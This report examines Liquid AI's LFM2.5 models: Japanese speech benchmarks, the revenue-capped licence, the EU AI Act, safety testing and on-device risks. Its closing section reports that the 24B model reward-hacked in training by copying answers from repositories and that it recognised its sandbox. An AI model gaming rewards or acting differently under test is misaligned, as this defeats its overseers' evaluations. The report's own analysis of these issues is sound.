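Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-JP* measures transcription by characters, since written Japanese doesn't separate words with spaces. The error rates, in percent, vary widely between datasets:

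| Test | LFM2.5-Audio-JP | Whisper-large-v3 | ReazonSpeech-NeMo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 8 | 4.42 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| JSUT Basic 5000 | 8.07 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| ReazonSpeech | 24.24 | 14.9 | 11.2 |

The model makes about half as many errors as Whisper on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, but far more on ReazonSpeech, which comes from television broadcasts. The other models' scores come from a separate project, so small differences may reflect the test set-up. One of the dedicated recognisers would work better for an app that has to process television or similar speech.

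LFM2.5-Audio-JP, the Japanese model, roughly matches Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on two conversation tests graded by GPT-4o, and scores about twice as high as two Japanese versions of Moshi, Kyutai's speech model. The card reports the highest grade GPT-4o gave each answer, which makes these scores look better than an average would. All four models are very poor at following precise instructions. LFM2.5-Audio-JP scores 0.143 out of 1, and the best of the others scores 0.151.

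For LFM3, Liquid AI developed its own audio encoder to replace the one derived from NVIDIA's recogniser.

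## What does the licence allow, and what safeguards come with the weights?

Anyone can download the LFM2.5 models, but a company with annual revenue of $10 million or more has to pay Liquid AI to use them commercially. The LFM Open License v1.0 (full text in Liquid AI's *LFM License*) adapts Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, mainly by adding this revenue limit. Like Apache 2.0, it lets people use, change and pass on the models without charge.

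The licence defines commercial use as any use for "direct or indirect commercial advantage", so a company can owe a fee without selling anything made with the model. A manufacturer with $50 million in revenue that uses Instruct to summarise its own maintenance records would probably have to pay. In a guide to the licence updated on October 15, 2026, Liquid AI allows companies of any size to research, test and evaluate the models internally for free. This clarification is useful because the licence doesn't mention such an exception, and testing a model for a future product arguably brings an indirect advantage.

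Charities and universities can use the models for research and other non-commercial purposes, whatever their revenue. Liquid AI's *Build with Liquid* describes free use more broadly, saying non-profit use is "always free". A large non-profit hospital that wants to use a model in a paid service should rely on the licence's narrower wording and ask the company first.

People who change a model own their changes and can keep them private. If they distribute the altered model, they must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep Liquid AI's copyright notices. They can add their own terms, but the revenue limit still applies to everyone who uses the altered model.

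### What happens when a company outgrows the limit?

Suppose that a software company with $6 million in revenue fine-tunes Instruct to summarise appointments for clinics:

| Event | Effect under the licence |
|---|---|
| The company sells the product at $6 million in revenue | It pays Liquid AI nothing and can keep its fine-tuned model private |
| A hospital group with $200 million in revenue buys the product | The software company still pays nothing, but the hospital group needs its own licence for commercial use |
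| The software company's revenue reaches $11 million | Its right to free commercial use ends, so it must buy a licence or stop |
| It carries on without a licence | It loses all rights and must delete every copy, including its fine-tuned model |

The licence counts the revenue of every company under common control, so a takeover by a large group could also push the software company over the limit immediately, even if its own revenue were still $6 million.

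The licence calls its permissions "perpetual" and "irrevocable", but they depend on its conditions. It sets no price for larger companies, gives them no grace period, and doesn't specify which 12 months count as a year or what happens to copies already on customers' devices. A growing company would therefore do better to agree a price before building its product around the model than to negotiate afterwards, when switching is expensive.

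Liquid AI says it wants to encourage research and free projects, however many users they attract, while charging enterprises and projects that earn a lot from its models, so it based the limit on revenue rather than the number of users. But the licence counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to the model. A shop chain with $30 million in sales would have to pay for a small internal tool, while a start-up that earns $9 million entirely from LFM2.5 would not.

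### Is LFM2.5 open source?

In the launch post, Liquid AI describes the models as open-weight and says people can "download, fine-tune, and deploy without restrictions". "Open-weight" is accurate, but the revenue limit is a restriction. *Build with Liquid* also calls models under this licence "open-source".

The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. LFM2.5 doesn't meet it:

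| Requirement | LFM2.5 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can use the model for any purpose without asking permission | No, because larger companies need a commercial licence |
| Anyone can change and share it for any purpose | Only within the revenue limit if the purpose is commercial |
| The parameters are available under approved terms | The parameters are available, but under Liquid AI's own terms |
| The developer describes all the training data in detail | No |
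| The developer publishes the complete training code | No |

The definition requires developers to describe the training data's origin, selection and processing in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent model, but they don't have to publish the data itself. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) calls the data-sharing rules contentious. Even under a looser rule on data, LFM2.5 would not meet the definition, because its licence limits commercial use.

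Outside catalogues reach similar conclusions. ScanCode LicenseDB's *LFM Open License v1.0* classifies the licence as "source-available", meaning that people can inspect the material but not use it freely for every purpose. The European Open Source AI Index's *LFM2* (2026), which assesses the earlier LFM2-24B-A2B, found no training code, no information about data sources, and nothing in the model card about risks to later users.

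Liquid AI publishes Base, the fine-tuning notebooks and the technical report on LFM2, as well as the finished models. This may be enough for a small company adapting the model to its own documents. Researchers are more limited, because they can't search the training data for benchmark questions, copyrighted books or personal information.

### How does the EU's AI Act apply?

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a model falls under these rules if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties such as safety evaluations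 and incident reports.

The Commission's formula for ordinary language models is the one used earlier for LFM2.5: six operations per parameter per training token. Applied to the published figures, it gives these estimates:

| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | 19 trillion | 0.3 × 10²³ | No |
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | No |
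| LFM2-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 11 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | No |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Base | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | Yes |
| LFM2.5-24B-A2B | About 2 billion | 35 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Yes |

LFM2.5-1.2B is about twice the lower threshold and a fiftieth of the upper one. LFM2-1.2B had the same design but fell below the lower threshold, so the extra pretraining probably brought LFM2.5-1.2B within the Act's scope. The table's figure for the 24B model includes only the parameters active for each token. Counting all 24 billion would give about 5 × 10²⁴, still below the upper threshold.

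These classifications are inferences rather than official rulings. The Commission allows exceptions for models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, and its guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU.

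LFM2.5 probably doesn't qualify for this exemption. The guidelines don't discuss Liquid AI's licence, but they exclude licences that let the developer charge for use of the model. They also treat a model as monetised if academic use is free but commercial or large-scale use requires payment. Liquid AI's revenue limit isn't among the Commission's examples, but it works in much the same way. If this reading is right, Liquid AI must provide the full documentation and, as an American company, needs a representative in the EU.

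The exemption wouldn't remove the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Neither the launch post nor the Base model card mentions these documents, although Liquid AI may have published them elsewhere.

The Act gives developers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2, 2025 comply, but LFM2.5 was released later, so it gets no such delay. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

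Customers who fine-tune LFM2.5 will rarely take on a model developer's duties. The European Commission applies those duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original model's training computation. For LFM2.5-1.2B, that would mean training the whole model on about 9.3 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning on a million examples of 1,000 tokens each would use about a ten-thousandth of that.

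Products built on the models may also have to meet EU watermarking requirements for AI-generated content, which begin to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The launch post doesn't mention a watermark in the audio model's speech, so a developer of a European voice app may have to add one.

### What safety testing did Liquid AI publish?

The launch post contains dozens of benchmark scores for the January models but no safety test results. In the model card for Base, Liquid AI recommends heavy fine-tuning followed by uses such as medical assistants, but the card has no section on risks. Neither page describes attempts to make the models produce harmful content.

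The audio model is a partial exception. Its average on VoiceBench, the set of spoken requests described earlier, includes a score on AdvBench, which tests how often a model refuses harmful requests. The average and the other eight scores imply a refusal rate of about 99 percent.

*LFM2 Technical Report* gives LFM2-Audio, the previous audio model, an AdvBench score of 98.85 percent, compared with 88.46 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 44.23 percent for Moshi. These scores are consistent with a set of 520 requests, which would mean LFM2-Audio refused 514 of them.

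Both audio models reliably refuse blunt requests for harmful help, but AdvBench doesn't test requests disguised as fiction or spread over several turns. It also can't detect excessive caution, since a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The results don't apply to Instruct or Thinking, whose later training was different.

LFM2's training is another reason to test the text models separately. Liquid AI filtered refusals out of the fine-tuning data, which presumably made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests but may also have removed examples of justified refusals. None of the data's nine categories is specifically for safety. It is unknown whether Liquid AI used the same filter for LFM2.5.

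For the LFM2 vision models, Liquid AI screened some large image collections for content that wasn't "safe-for-work" and removed about 0.1 percent of the samples. The report's limitations section covers hardware, limited knowledge, images, sound and document search, but not misuse.

The licence offers the models "as is", without warranty, and makes users responsible for deciding whether a model suits their purpose. App developers therefore need to run their own safety tests on the version they plan to ship, after any fine-tuning and rounding. The tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A model that passes 300 varied tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1 percent.

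### What changes when the weights are on the device?

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter prompts and answers, keep logs to detect misuse, and replace a faulty model for every user at once. None of these controls comes with downloaded weights. An app developer can add a filter, but it takes up memory and processing time on the phone, and anyone can avoid it by running the model outside the app.

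Liquid AI can stop offering a model but can't retrieve the copies people already have. Hugging Face counted 13,029 downloads of Base in one month. The AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer to recall a model, but recalling a model like this one would mostly prevent new downloads. An app developer can still replace the model through an update if the device goes online and the user installs the update.

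The licence does little to fill this gap because it has no acceptable-use rules. For example, it doesn't prohibit using LFM2.5 to run a scam, though doing so might break the law.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, whether or not the developer intends it. Models learn to refuse in training, so further training could weaken refusals as easily as it weakened tool calling in the Tajik adaptation of LFM2.5-2.6B. Someone who wants a model without refusals can also start from Base, which never had Instruct's later training.

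The lack of server logs also protects ordinary users' privacy. Someone can ask about an illness or a debt without leaving a record with the model's maker, although the app may still store the conversation or send it elsewhere.

The 1.2B model's limited knowledge makes some kinds of misuse less worrying. Someone seeking expert help with a weapon would get unreliable advice, probably worse than a larger open-weight model could give. But LFM3-1.7B's much higher GPQA score suggests that this protection is weakening.

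Limited knowledge is less of an obstacle to spam, harassment and simple scams, which mainly require fluent writing. At 70 tokens a second, a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra could generate a 150-token message about every two seconds, with no fee per message and no provider monitoring it. Limited knowledge can also cause accidental harm, for example if a parent asks about a medicine and the model confidently gives the wrong dose.

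### Cheating in the 24B model's training

In October, Liquid AI disclosed that LFM2.5-24B-A2B had cheated during part of its training. The model searched for finished answers in a software project's change history or on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks. Developers call this reward hacking. When training rewards only the right answer, a copied answer earns the same reward as a solved one. The model also identified its environment as a sandbox, an isolated environment for training and testing.

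Liquid AI suggested the model may have learned this behaviour from similar patterns in its training data. The company tightened its sandboxes and says all its published benchmark scores for the model come from sealed environments.

Sealing the environment protects the scores, but it doesn't show that the model would no longer cheat if it could. Liquid AI gave no figures for how often the model cheated, or for how the released version behaves when it can access the answers. This matters because the model is meant to work as an agent on people's laptops, where it may have access to files and the web. Its ability to detect a sandbox also makes safety tests harder to trust, because it may behave differently in a test than in real use.
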